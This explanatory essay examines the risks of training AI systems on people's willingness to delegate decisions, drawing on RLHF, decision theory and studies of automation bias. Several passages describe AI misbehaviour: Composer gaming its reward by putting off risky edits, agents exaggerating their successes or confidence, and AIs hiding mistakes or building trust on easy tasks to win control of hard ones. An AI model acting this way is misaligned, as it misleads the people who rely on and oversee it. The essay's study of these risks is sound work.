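# Risks of training AI systems to maximize human willingness to delegate

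## What it means to reward an AI for being handed decisions

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents partly on human reactions. People compare two answers, press a thumbs-up button or accept a suggestion, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system to earn favourable reactions more often. A developer could also train on a person's willingness to delegate, meaning how ready the person is to let the AI make or carry out a decision without reviewing its choice first. The idea has some appeal because people tend to hand decisions to those they think able and well-intentioned. The risk is that training reinforces whatever raises the measured willingness, whether or not it improves the AI's decisions.

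### Advice, approval and delegation

Suppose a woman has to choose among the dozen pension funds her employer offers. If she asks an AI how the funds differ in charges and risk and then picks one herself, she is taking advice. If she asks it to name a fund, reads its reasons and signs the form, this is adoption, which means accepting an AI's suggestion after seeing it. If she gives the AI access to her pension account and leaves the choice to it, this is delegation. Reliance covers both adoption and delegation.

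Adoption and delegation differ in the evidence she has when she commits herself. If she adopts, she can look at the fund, its charges and perhaps its record. If she delegates, she has only what came before the choice: her past dealings with the AI, whatever it told her about how it would choose, and her sense of what sort of problem this is. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, build a mathematical model of this situation. They define a delegate as an AI agent that a person employs to act "without reviewing its choice". The person in their model sees only some features of the case in front of her and cannot tell apart the cases that share those features. She hands over if she expects the machine to do better than she would, on average, across that whole group. (They use "delegate" and "adopt" as synonyms, which does no harm in a model where nobody sees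 the machine's choice beforehand.)

In practice the line can blur. Someone who signs the form without reading it has adopted on paper and delegated in fact.

### What a developer can record

Developers can't observe willingness to delegate directly, so they have to use a recorded proxy. The simplest is a stated answer. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults, each of whom judged one scenario from each of nine areas of life, such as personal finance. Respondents were told to assume that an AI could do the task completely, then asked "how much of the task would you want it to do?", on a five-point scale from none to the entire amount. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, as did people who expected to save money or had used AI for the task before. The answers therefore seem to reflect more than whether people want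 to hand over a task, even though the question asked them to take the AI's ability for granted.

The survey also shows how much a single scale can leave out. Wheeler and colleagues invited everyone who wanted some automation to describe in their own words how the AI should go about the task. In about 48% of the usable replies, people asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself, and in 66% they asked it to help or work alongside them. A reply could count in both groups. In another 8.8%, people explicitly kept a review, a veto or the final decision for themselves. Someone who ticks "a lot" may well want the AI to prepare the paperwork for them to sign, which is not delegation.

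A choice made before any output appears fits the definition better. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), participants could perform an operation themselves or hand it to an agent through an interface, so the researchers could observe delegation directly instead of relying on participants' reports. The operations ranged from reading records, which is harmless, to deleting them, which is hard to undo. The pension equivalent is a "choose for me" button that the woman presses before any fund appears on the screen.

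Acceptance after seeing the output is easier to collect because most software already logs it, but it measures adoption of the output rather than willingness to delegate. Behavioural measures include whether the user has switched on automatic approval, leaves the AI's work in place, and is still using the service a year later. Continued use is the weakest indicator of the three, since a user may stay with a service that manages her pension because moving it is a nuisance.

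### From answers to a reward

The standard way to train a model on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of a course on RLHF, puts instruction tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning at the start of the training pipeline. Instruction tuning produces a language model that responds sensibly to requests. In the version described here, human judgement enters at the next stage.

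In ordinary RLHF, a rater compares two of the model's responses to a request, such as "choose my pension fund", and picks the better one. To train for delegation, the developer would instead ask the rater something like "which of these would you rather hand the decision to?" The responses would then have to be what the AI says before the person hands over the decision, so training would reinforce things like its questions about her retirement plans, its outline of how it would choose, and its assurances.

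Raters disagree with each other and with themselves, so the next step treats their choices as probabilities. The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

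where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%.

Nobody knows the scores in advance. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to supply them, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the push is hardest where the reward model had predicted the wrong winner. Once trained, the reward model can score responses that no person has ever read.

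Reinforcement learning then uses those scores. The language model, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy and the symbol $\pi$, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that the quantity to maximize is

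$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL is a measure of how far the two models' outputs differ, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. Paired comparisons can therefore show that one pitch makes the woman more willing to hand over her pension than another does, but not whether she would hand it over after hearing either one. To learn that, a developer would have to ask for a yes or no answer and fit $P(\text{yes})=\sigma(r(x,y))$, where a score of zero means a 50% chance of delegation.

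The reward also has no term for how the fund performs. Competence here means how good the AI's decisions turn out to be by the woman's own standards once she knows the results. It can affect the reward only through her estimate of it on the day she answers.

With behavioural signals a developer can skip the reward model and use the behaviour itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company behind the code editor Cursor does this for Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

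$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds a quarter. So the policy that earns the most speaks up when it has at least a one-in-four chance and otherwise stays quiet. (The reward they really use also allows for the size of the suggestion, among other things.) The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

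If "accepted" were replaced with "handed over", the same few lines would train an assistant to offer to make a decision for someone whenever they were likely enough to agree.

### Who collects these signals already

Cursor plainly trains on user responses at a large scale, since its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which turns user responses into reward and can produce a new version every five hours. In tests on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code more often (up 2.28%) and users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups (down 3.13%).

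Anthropic measures something closer to delegation in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic suspects that many people click through the prompts by reflex. In an experiment that supports this, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Many of the approvals in that 97% are therefore probably cases where users left the decision to Claude.

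Approval settings are also imperfect evidence of willingness to delegate. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let about 20% of sessions run on full automatic approval, and that the share rises with experience. Growing trust may partly explain the rise, but users also take on more ambitious tasks as the product improves. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automated check as the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. As a result, users who have never opened the settings menu now look the same in the logs as users who chose to delegate.

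These are product statistics, and Anthropic gives no indication that it trains on them. No developer is known to have declared willingness to delegate as a training objective. Cursor's acceptance reward comes closest, but it rewards adoption. Companies publish few of their reward functions, so the lack of a declaration is weak evidence about what they do in private.

### The case for the target

There is a decent case for training on this signal. Whether the woman should hand over her pension depends on whether the AI understands funds, whether it would favour a provider that pays its developer, and whether it has understood that she plans to retire early. To have raters grade these qualities separately, a developer would need to list them all and weight them. Asking her "Would you hand this over?" covers skill, values and fit in a single question and lets her decide how much each one matters.

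A person can choose to delegate to an AI without believing it is perfect. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a choice that a principal, the person who delegates, makes under uncertainty, based on her beliefs about several factors together. The paper gives the example of the many people who leave their investments to an adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. Their interests differ a little from the adviser's, but they delegate because they judge the arrangement good enough, and a yes-or-no decision to delegate records that judgment.

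Expecting an AI to be accurate is a good reason to delegate to it, and this expectation does affect people's willingness. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which used grammar, travel and image-question tasks, participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be accurate were substantially more likely to hand decisions to it. But general trust in automation also predicted delegation, and that is a trait of the person, not a judgment about the particular system. Knowing more about AI made no reliable difference.

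The most distinctive advantage of this reward is that people can say whether they would delegate a decision even when nobody can check the AI's work. If an AI recommends a pension to a woman, nobody will know for twenty-five years whether the choice was good, and a rater who graded the recommendation today would be guessing. She can still say whether she would let the AI choose, which she has to decide anyway. But if she is too confident in the AI, no result will arrive to correct her before training uses her answer.

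The argument holds up better where results arrive quickly. Jackson and colleagues say of Composer that real users, who have work to finish, are a stricter test than a benchmark, and that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The reward did not always meet that condition. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward carried no penalty for code it had not written. The engineers noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward. It is hard to think of a similar warning sign for pension advice, where results arrive much more slowly.

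### Why the question matters now

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken up for human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task.

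Writers on AI risk also distinguish handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put an AI in a position to do them serious harm and rely on it not wanting to. They hand off decisions when the AI in effect decides, even if a human formally approves. Either can happen without the other. If a woman lets an AI choose among her employer's twelve regulated funds, and it can do nothing else, she hands off the decision but very little trust. If she picks the fund herself but gives the AI her password so that it can fill in the forms, she is trusting it a good deal without letting it decide. An AI might also be perfectly honest and obedient but more willing to take risks than she is, which is a reason to trust it with the password but keep the choice. Asking her only whether she would hand the task over doesn't separate her trust in the AI from her willingness to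 let it decide.

Some researchers doubt that people will be able to keep refusing to delegate decisions to AI. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, written for the AI safety organization Redwood Research in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argues that as AI systems grow more capable, it becomes uncompetitive and then infeasible to avoid deferring to them on more and more decisions. He uses "full deference" to mean that AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions, at a stage when humans could no longer contain them if they proved badly misaligned. He expects people to defer on particular tasks well before then. But he thinks deferring in a rush poses huge risks, would much prefer to buy more time, and wants humans to keep the long-run decisions about values.

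Greenblatt has in mind open-ended work that is very hard to check, which is where developers are most tempted to ask whether people are willing to defer to an AI. Redwood Research's plan relies on behavioural tests of the AIs, and he warns developers not to overfit to those tests because the results would then mean little. The warning applies fairly strongly to willingness. If people's willingness to defer is supposed to indicate that deferring is wise, a developer who trains an AI to increase it makes the indicator unreliable.

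*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organization Forethought, argues that people should want to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs. Developers can aim to make AIs moral, whereas no such aim guided human evolution, so AIs could become more virtuous than people. They could also become far more intelligent, and fast enough to make decisions that rapid technological change will leave humans no time to make. The essay answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity mainly by arguing that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, including digital minds, and that on several plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than who had a say in them. Readers who think legitimacy has value in itself will not accept the second reply.

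But the essay bases its case on properties of the AI that someone could test, not on people's willingness to delegate. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, along with stable preferences, openness to revising their values, real ability in philosophy, and a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company. The essay also predicts that people may refuse to believe an AI whose correct moral answers contradict their own views. If so, training for willingness to delegate would favour AIs whose answers people already agree with.

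## When willingness to delegate tracks competence

If people delegated to an AI exactly when it was good enough for the job, training on their willingness to delegate would come close to training on competence. Decision theorists have worked out what "good enough" means for an ideal reasoner. Experiments show that people follow this standard fairly closely in some settings and deviate widely from it in others.

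### The delegation threshold

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, consider a software engineer who can build a feature herself or pay an AI agent to build it. A working feature is worth $r$ to her. Building it costs her effort $e$ and always succeeds, which leaves her with $r-e$. Delegating costs a smaller fee $c$, but the AI succeeds only with probability $p$, so she can expect $rp-c$. She does better to delegate when

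$$rp-c>r-e,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>1-\frac{e-c}{r}.$$

The right-hand side is her delegation threshold. Suppose $r=10$, $e=4$ and $c=1$. Doing the work herself leaves her with $10-4=6$. An AI that succeeds 70% of the time also gives her $10\times0.7-1=6$, so her threshold is 0.7. Compared with doing the work herself, she gains 2 by delegating to an AI that succeeds 90% of the time and loses 2 by delegating to one that succeeds half the time.

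The threshold rises with the stakes. If the feature is worth 100 and the costs stay the same, the AI has to succeed more than 97% of the time. The formula assumes that a failure does no damage beyond the lost feature. If a failure also does damage $h$, $r+h$ replaces $r$, so damage of 20 raises the threshold in the first example from 0.7 to 0.9.

People also fail at their own tasks. If the engineer succeeds with probability $q$, her threshold falls to $q-(e-c)/r$, which is 0.5 when $q=0.8$. She can then reasonably delegate to an AI that fails more often than she does, because it saves her the effort. (If delegating costs her some of her skill over time, $q$ falls and the threshold falls with it, though the AI is no better than before.)

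This makes her yes or no a rather coarse measure of competence. If an AI improves from 75% to 95%, she gains another 2 each time she delegates, but she would have said yes anyway. If a more assured tone raises her estimate of an AI from 65% to 75%, her answer changes from no to yes even though the AI is no better. A developer who collects answers from many people with different thresholds will detect more of the real improvement, but also the effect of the tone.

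### Trusting an agent with every decision

The threshold applies to one kind of task. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, ask what it would take for a reasonable person to let someone else make any decision at all for her. Their answer is a condition called total trust. Take any quantity $X$ that she might care about, such as the payoff of a bet. If all she learned was that the agent expects $X$ to be at least $t$, she would expect it to be at least $t$ too:

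$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t\big]\ \ge\ t\qquad\text{for every } X \text{ and } t.$$

Here $\pi$ is her own probabilities, and the inner $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's expectation, which she may not know. The theorem is that an ideal reasoner who wants the same things as the agent will be willing to let it make every decision if and only if she totally trusts it. Dorst and colleagues also show that total trust is equivalent to always expecting the agent's estimates to be more accurate than one's own.

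*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives an example in which the world is in state $a$ or state $b$, and a person gives each a 50% chance. If the state is $a$, the AI gives $a$ an 80% chance, and if the state is $b$, it gives $b$ a 90% chance. The person has to choose between one option that pays 1 in $a$ and loses 1 in $b$, and another that does the reverse. She expects zero from either. In state $a$, the AI expects $0.8-0.2=0.6$ from the first option, so it picks the first. In state $b$, it expects $0.9-0.1=0.8$ from the second, so it picks the second. She gets 1 in both states if she delegates, so she should delegate. Total trust doesn't require the AI to be certain of the state, and in this example it never is.

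Total trust can fail even when an AI is skilled enough to be useful. Suppose an AI forecasts a 90% or 10% chance of rain, equally often, but it actually rains 70% of the time after the first forecast and 30% after the second. Someone with no idea about the weather does well to let it decide on an even bet, where she wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. When the AI accepts, she gains 0.4 on average. If she instead loses 4 when it stays dry, the AI still accepts at 90%, because its forecast implies an average gain of $0.9-0.4=0.5$, but her real average is $0.7-1.2=-0.5$. She should keep this decision and refuse the bet. The AI is equally skilled in both cases, yet her willingness to delegate the even bet is a poor guide to whether she should delegate the other one.

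### Delegating to an agent with different values

The discussion so far assumes that the AI wants what the person wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* drops this assumption and finds that delegating everything then requires near-perfect alignment. If a person is willing to delegate every decision in a rich enough range, it must be true that she would adopt the AI's preferences if she learned exactly what it believes and values.

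The proof shows that a single disagreement of the following kind is enough to rule out delegating everything. Suppose that, knowing the AI's beliefs and values, she would still prefer option $a$ where the AI prefers option $b$. Someone could then offer a choice between two plans that differ only when the AI has those beliefs and values, in which case one leads to $a$ and the other to $b$. The AI would choose the plan that leads to $b$, but she would prefer the other plan, so she should have kept this decision.

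When the range of decisions is narrower, she can sensibly leave them all to the AI without agreeing with it about each one. In the paper's example, she thinks rain is 50% likely and will face a bet that pays $1-x$ if it rains and loses $x$ if it doesn't. The AI is badly underconfident, giving rain a 60% chance when it is certain and a 40% chance when it is impossible. If $x$ is 0.55, she would turn the bet down, but the AI would accept it exactly when she would win. Delegating doesn't leave her worse off at any value of $x$. But at $x=0.9$, if she learned that the AI had said 60%, she would know that rain was coming and want the bet, and the AI would refuse it.

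Delegating to someone with different values is worthwhile if the benefit of their information exceeds the loss from the difference in values. The paper imagines Alice, who can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance. Opening it brings her 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Bob can learn one value that isn't in the box before he decides whether to open it. If he shared Alice's values, letting him decide would bring her 2.33 on average. But Bob values every payoff either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, with equal chance, so she would get only 1.92. His information would gain her 0.33 and his different values would lose her 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

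Delegation can also be worthwhile because the agent has access to better decisions, which the paper calls its reach. In another example, Bob thinks exactly as Alice does, but he can open two good boxes that she can't. Delegating raises her average payoff from 0.67 to 1.9 per box, so Bob could charge any fee below 1.23 and still leave her better off, even though the fee sets his interests against hers. Reach can also harm her if it exposes her to worse options than she would have faced on her own.

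All of this assumes an ideal reasoner, which nobody is. Even an ideal reasoner's willingness to delegate would be tied to a type of decision, with its own stakes and range of options. If a developer combined answers about many types of decision into one score, a person's willingness to let the AI pick a restaurant would help train how it persuades people to let it choose their pension.

### When misalignment might go undetected

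Alice knows how Bob's values might differ from hers and how likely each difference is. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who does not know these probabilities. For example, a hospital could let an AI choose which patients get a treatment without knowing whether the AI is trying to help or harm them. Each patient counts as +1 if the treatment benefits them, −1 if it harms them, and 0 if they are untreated. The hospital knows what share of each group would benefit. It can fix how many patients the AI treats and limit what the AI learns about them.

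Suppose 4/9 of a group of patients would benefit from treatment, and the AI sees everything about them and treats 4/9 of the group. A well-meaning AI treats exactly the patients who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, while a hostile one treats only patients whom treatment will harm, for a payoff of −4/9. With unrestricted information, relying more on the AI always lowers the hospital's worst-case payoff by as much as it raises the best-case payoff. If the hospital gives the worst case a weight of 5/8, full reliance is worth −1/9, and the hospital does better to treat nobody.

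Limiting the AI's information improves the payoff from relying on it. Suppose the hospital gives the AI only data that can't be used to single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefit, and lets it treat a sixth of the group. The best-case payoff is now 1/6. In the worst case, a third of the treated patients still benefit, so the payoff is −1/18. With the same weights, the weighted payoff is +1/36, so relying on the AI is worthwhile.

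The model also gives an order in which to rely on the AI for different groups of patients. Fudenberg and Liang imagine three age groups in which 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients would benefit from treatment. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it withdraws the AI from the third group first and from the first group last, because 4/9 is the closest to one half, the point where treating and not treating are equally good. Limiting information can guarantee at most that the treated patients do as well as their group's average, which is a weak guarantee in the third group, where one in ten benefits.

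In this model, an AI's skill is not evidence that it is safe, because a hostile AI can use the same information to find the wrong patients that a well-meaning AI uses to find the right ones. If people become more willing to delegate as they see more evidence of ability, they will become more willing to delegate to hostile AIs as well as well-meaning ones. The hospital may also agree to delegate largely because it has limited what the AI can do. A developer who rewarded the AI each time the hospital agreed would then be rewarding it for the hospital's own safeguards.

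### What people can learn from results

Fudenberg and Liang study a designer who decides once and never sees a result, and they leave learning from outcomes to future work. In *The Confidence Game* the engineer can learn, but only by delegating. She can reconsider if she trusts the AI too much and sees it fail, but when she trusts it too little, she does the work herself and never finds out what it would have done.

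She also needs a fair number of results. If her threshold is 0.7, she should not delegate to an AI that succeeds 60% of the time, but that AI has about a 38% chance of succeeding at seven or more of its first ten tasks. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* reports simulations in which a standard learning algorithm, repeatedly choosing whether to delegate, settled on the better choice as long as payoffs didn't vary too widely. The paper notes that this kind of trial and error is less useful when the stakes are higher.

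The evidence of competence must also come from a source other than the AI. If a coding agent writes a feature, writes the tests and summarizes the results, the engineer's record of its successes is largely the agent's own account. An agent that gains from delegation has a reason to exaggerate its successes in that account, and to overstate its confidence before a task.

Competitive trivia meets all three conditions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran 24 matches in which nine teams, made up of 23 experienced players, played alongside 16 AI agents. They recorded 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. For the delegation part, a moderator read out a question whose clues grew easier, and any human or AI player could buzz in and answer. A right answer won 10 points. A wrong one shut the whole team out of the question and could lose it 5 points. Teams couldn't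 check an AI's answer before it buzzed, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted was a form of delegation. In one match, after a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the AI immediately.

At the start the players knew only the AIs' nicknames, but they learned quickly. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team muted it, and teams muted more on topics such as music, where the AIs were weaker. The order in which teams picked AIs for later rounds roughly matched the points the AIs scored, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online. With only eight AIs in each tournament, the online figure could be due to chance.

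Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and captured 79% of the gain available to a team with perfect foresight. These figures are estimates, since nobody knows whether a human would have answered a question that an AI got wrong. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too readily and missed points that its AIs would have won.

The timing was much worse. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, and 73% came late, often after the AI had lost points. Another 18% came early, by almost ten questions on average in a round of twenty. Some of the lateness is unavoidable, because the perfect-foresight benchmark assumes knowledge of which questions an AI will miss, while a team has to watch it miss a few first. But a reward based on delegation would have the same lag, so an AI would keep earning it for some time after its performance stopped justifying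 it.

In the adoption part of the game, teams gave their own answer and then saw the answers of two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score. Gor and colleagues compared the features of explanations that accompanied correct answers with those of the explanations players chose. Whether an explanation showed an understanding of the question distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 76% accuracy, and coherent reasoning did so with 72% accuracy. Players' choices followed more superficial features, such as quotations (70%) and similarity of wording (66%). When players cited a confidence score as their reason for choosing an answer, they were right 52% of the time.

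With practice, the teams got better at picking the correct AI when the two disagreed, and their success rate rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Still, people seem to judge an AI better by its results than by its explanations. This comparison is loose, because the two parts of the game involved different tasks and nobody varied the explanations at random. The difference matters here because a rater who compares two AIs' pitches for a decision sees only the pitches, and so is more like a player reading explanations than one watching the score.

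### Trust that carries over from other tasks

Unlike a trivia team whose AI does one thing, most people use the same chatbot for many tasks, and its record at one task affects their willingness to delegate another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people worked through ten grammar checks, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. Before seeing the AI's answer to each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or delegate it. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After every item, participants saw both the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they hadn't delegated, so they had better evidence than the engineer in *The Confidence Game*.

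People carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task believing the AI to be 10 points more accurate than another person did began the next task believing it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. Once the researchers accounted for these impressions, the AI's real accuracy in the earlier task made no further difference to people's starting beliefs.

Suppose someone would delegate grammar checks if she thought the AI was right more than 70% of the time, but would normally start with an estimate of 60%. If the picture questions left her belief 40 points higher than it would otherwise have been, she would start the grammar task at about 72% and delegate to an AI that is right 30% of the time.

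Experience within the task corrected people, but slowly. When Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, implied a drop of ten points, participants lowered their estimates by about five. Among people with the same level of belief in the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability delegated less.

The researchers treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response, which is debatable. Outside the laboratory, an AI that is good at one thing is often better than average at another, so some carry-over is sensible. But carry-over gives a developer who trains on willingness to delegate an incentive to make the AI do very well at easy decisions that people can check, because this can lead them to delegate hard decisions that they can't check.

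### Feeling faster and being faster

Even someone who sees every result may not know whether delegating was worth it. To apply the threshold, she would have to compare the AI's work with what she would have achieved alone and the effort it would have taken her, but she doesn't observe either of those once she has used the AI.

In early 2025, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested how AI affected the speed of experienced open-source developers. It let them use AI on a random selection of their tasks and barred it on the others. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI was saving them time, and on average they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points, according to a later METR survey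 report (2026). They misjudged it even though they were professionals on familiar projects, with code that either worked or didn't. They used AI as an assistant, which is broader than delegation as defined here, but someone who misjudges how much an assistant helps will probably misjudge what she gains by delegating.

The slowdown is now out of date, since coding agents have improved a great deal. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study. By the raw estimates, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but the interval around each estimate included no effect. Becker and colleagues consider the figures unreliable and suspect that the true speed-up is larger.

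Their main reason is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though lower pay probably contributed, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. The data therefore probably left out the people and tasks that AI helped most. This makes it difficult to check willingness against results, because the more people want to use an AI, the harder it is to observe what they would have done without it.

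METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their answers because they knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

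In the same survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is close to a measure of willingness to delegate. METR treats this as weak evidence of the tools' value, partly because the answers varied widely and partly because most of the benefit of an employee's work goes to the employer.

METR's latest study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks by giving everyone the same one. In this pilot, published on November 30, participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot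 can't show how much either model helps compared with working alone. It does show which of the two models gets people further, and a developer could compare that ranking with which model people say they would rather delegate to.

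## What else moves people to hand over a decision

People learn something from an AI's results, though slowly, when they can see them. Often they see few or none, and then their willingness to rely on the AI depends on other things, such as how much effort it saves, how it words its answers, whether they like its conclusions, and which decisions they think a person ought to make. Psychologists have studied reliance on automated advice since the 1990s, and their two best-known findings point in opposite directions.

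### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself, even when the system is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where someone follows the system's recommendation despite evidence against it. A pilot makes an error of omission if he overlooks a failing engine because no warning light came on. He makes an error of commission if the light comes on by mistake and he shuts down a healthy engine, even though every other gauge reads normal.

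Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Students carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and some without. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right and visible to everyone. The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it did not flag and followed recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

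Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still does better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. Participants in their experiments chose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well applicants to a business school would do there. Those who had already watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants chose before seeing the forecasts that would determine their bonus, so they were deciding whether to delegate, whereas the flight students were deciding whether to follow advice they could already see.

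Other researchers have found that people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's. Wheeler and colleagues, who review this work, think the type of task explains much of the disagreement, because people rely less on algorithms for tasks they regard as subjective.

How easily people notice mistakes probably matters too. The flight students could catch the aid's errors only by checking other instruments, but the forecasting participants saw each miss. If people trust a system too much when they don't notice its errors and too little when they do, their willingness to delegate depends on both how common and how visible the errors are. Training an AI to maximize that willingness would then reward it for making its mistakes harder to notice, as well as for making fewer of them.

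### How often people follow wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. They gave 359 people in a laboratory seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that Shaw and Nave had set up to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, each with a short rationale.

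People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one.

The 80% somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often reach the same wrong answers by themselves. A better guide is the fall in accuracy, which was 14 points across all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer. People consulted it on only 53% of these. If it made no difference on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it.

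Still, it was reasonable to consult the chatbot, which was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone. Participants who had access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender", but they accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. The participants were poor at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. They were also overconfident. Their average confidence was 77%, against 65% for people working alone, and it didn't fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers.

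Participants who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This is a problem for a developer who trains on willingness to delegate, because the people most willing to delegate may be the least able to notice when they shouldn't.

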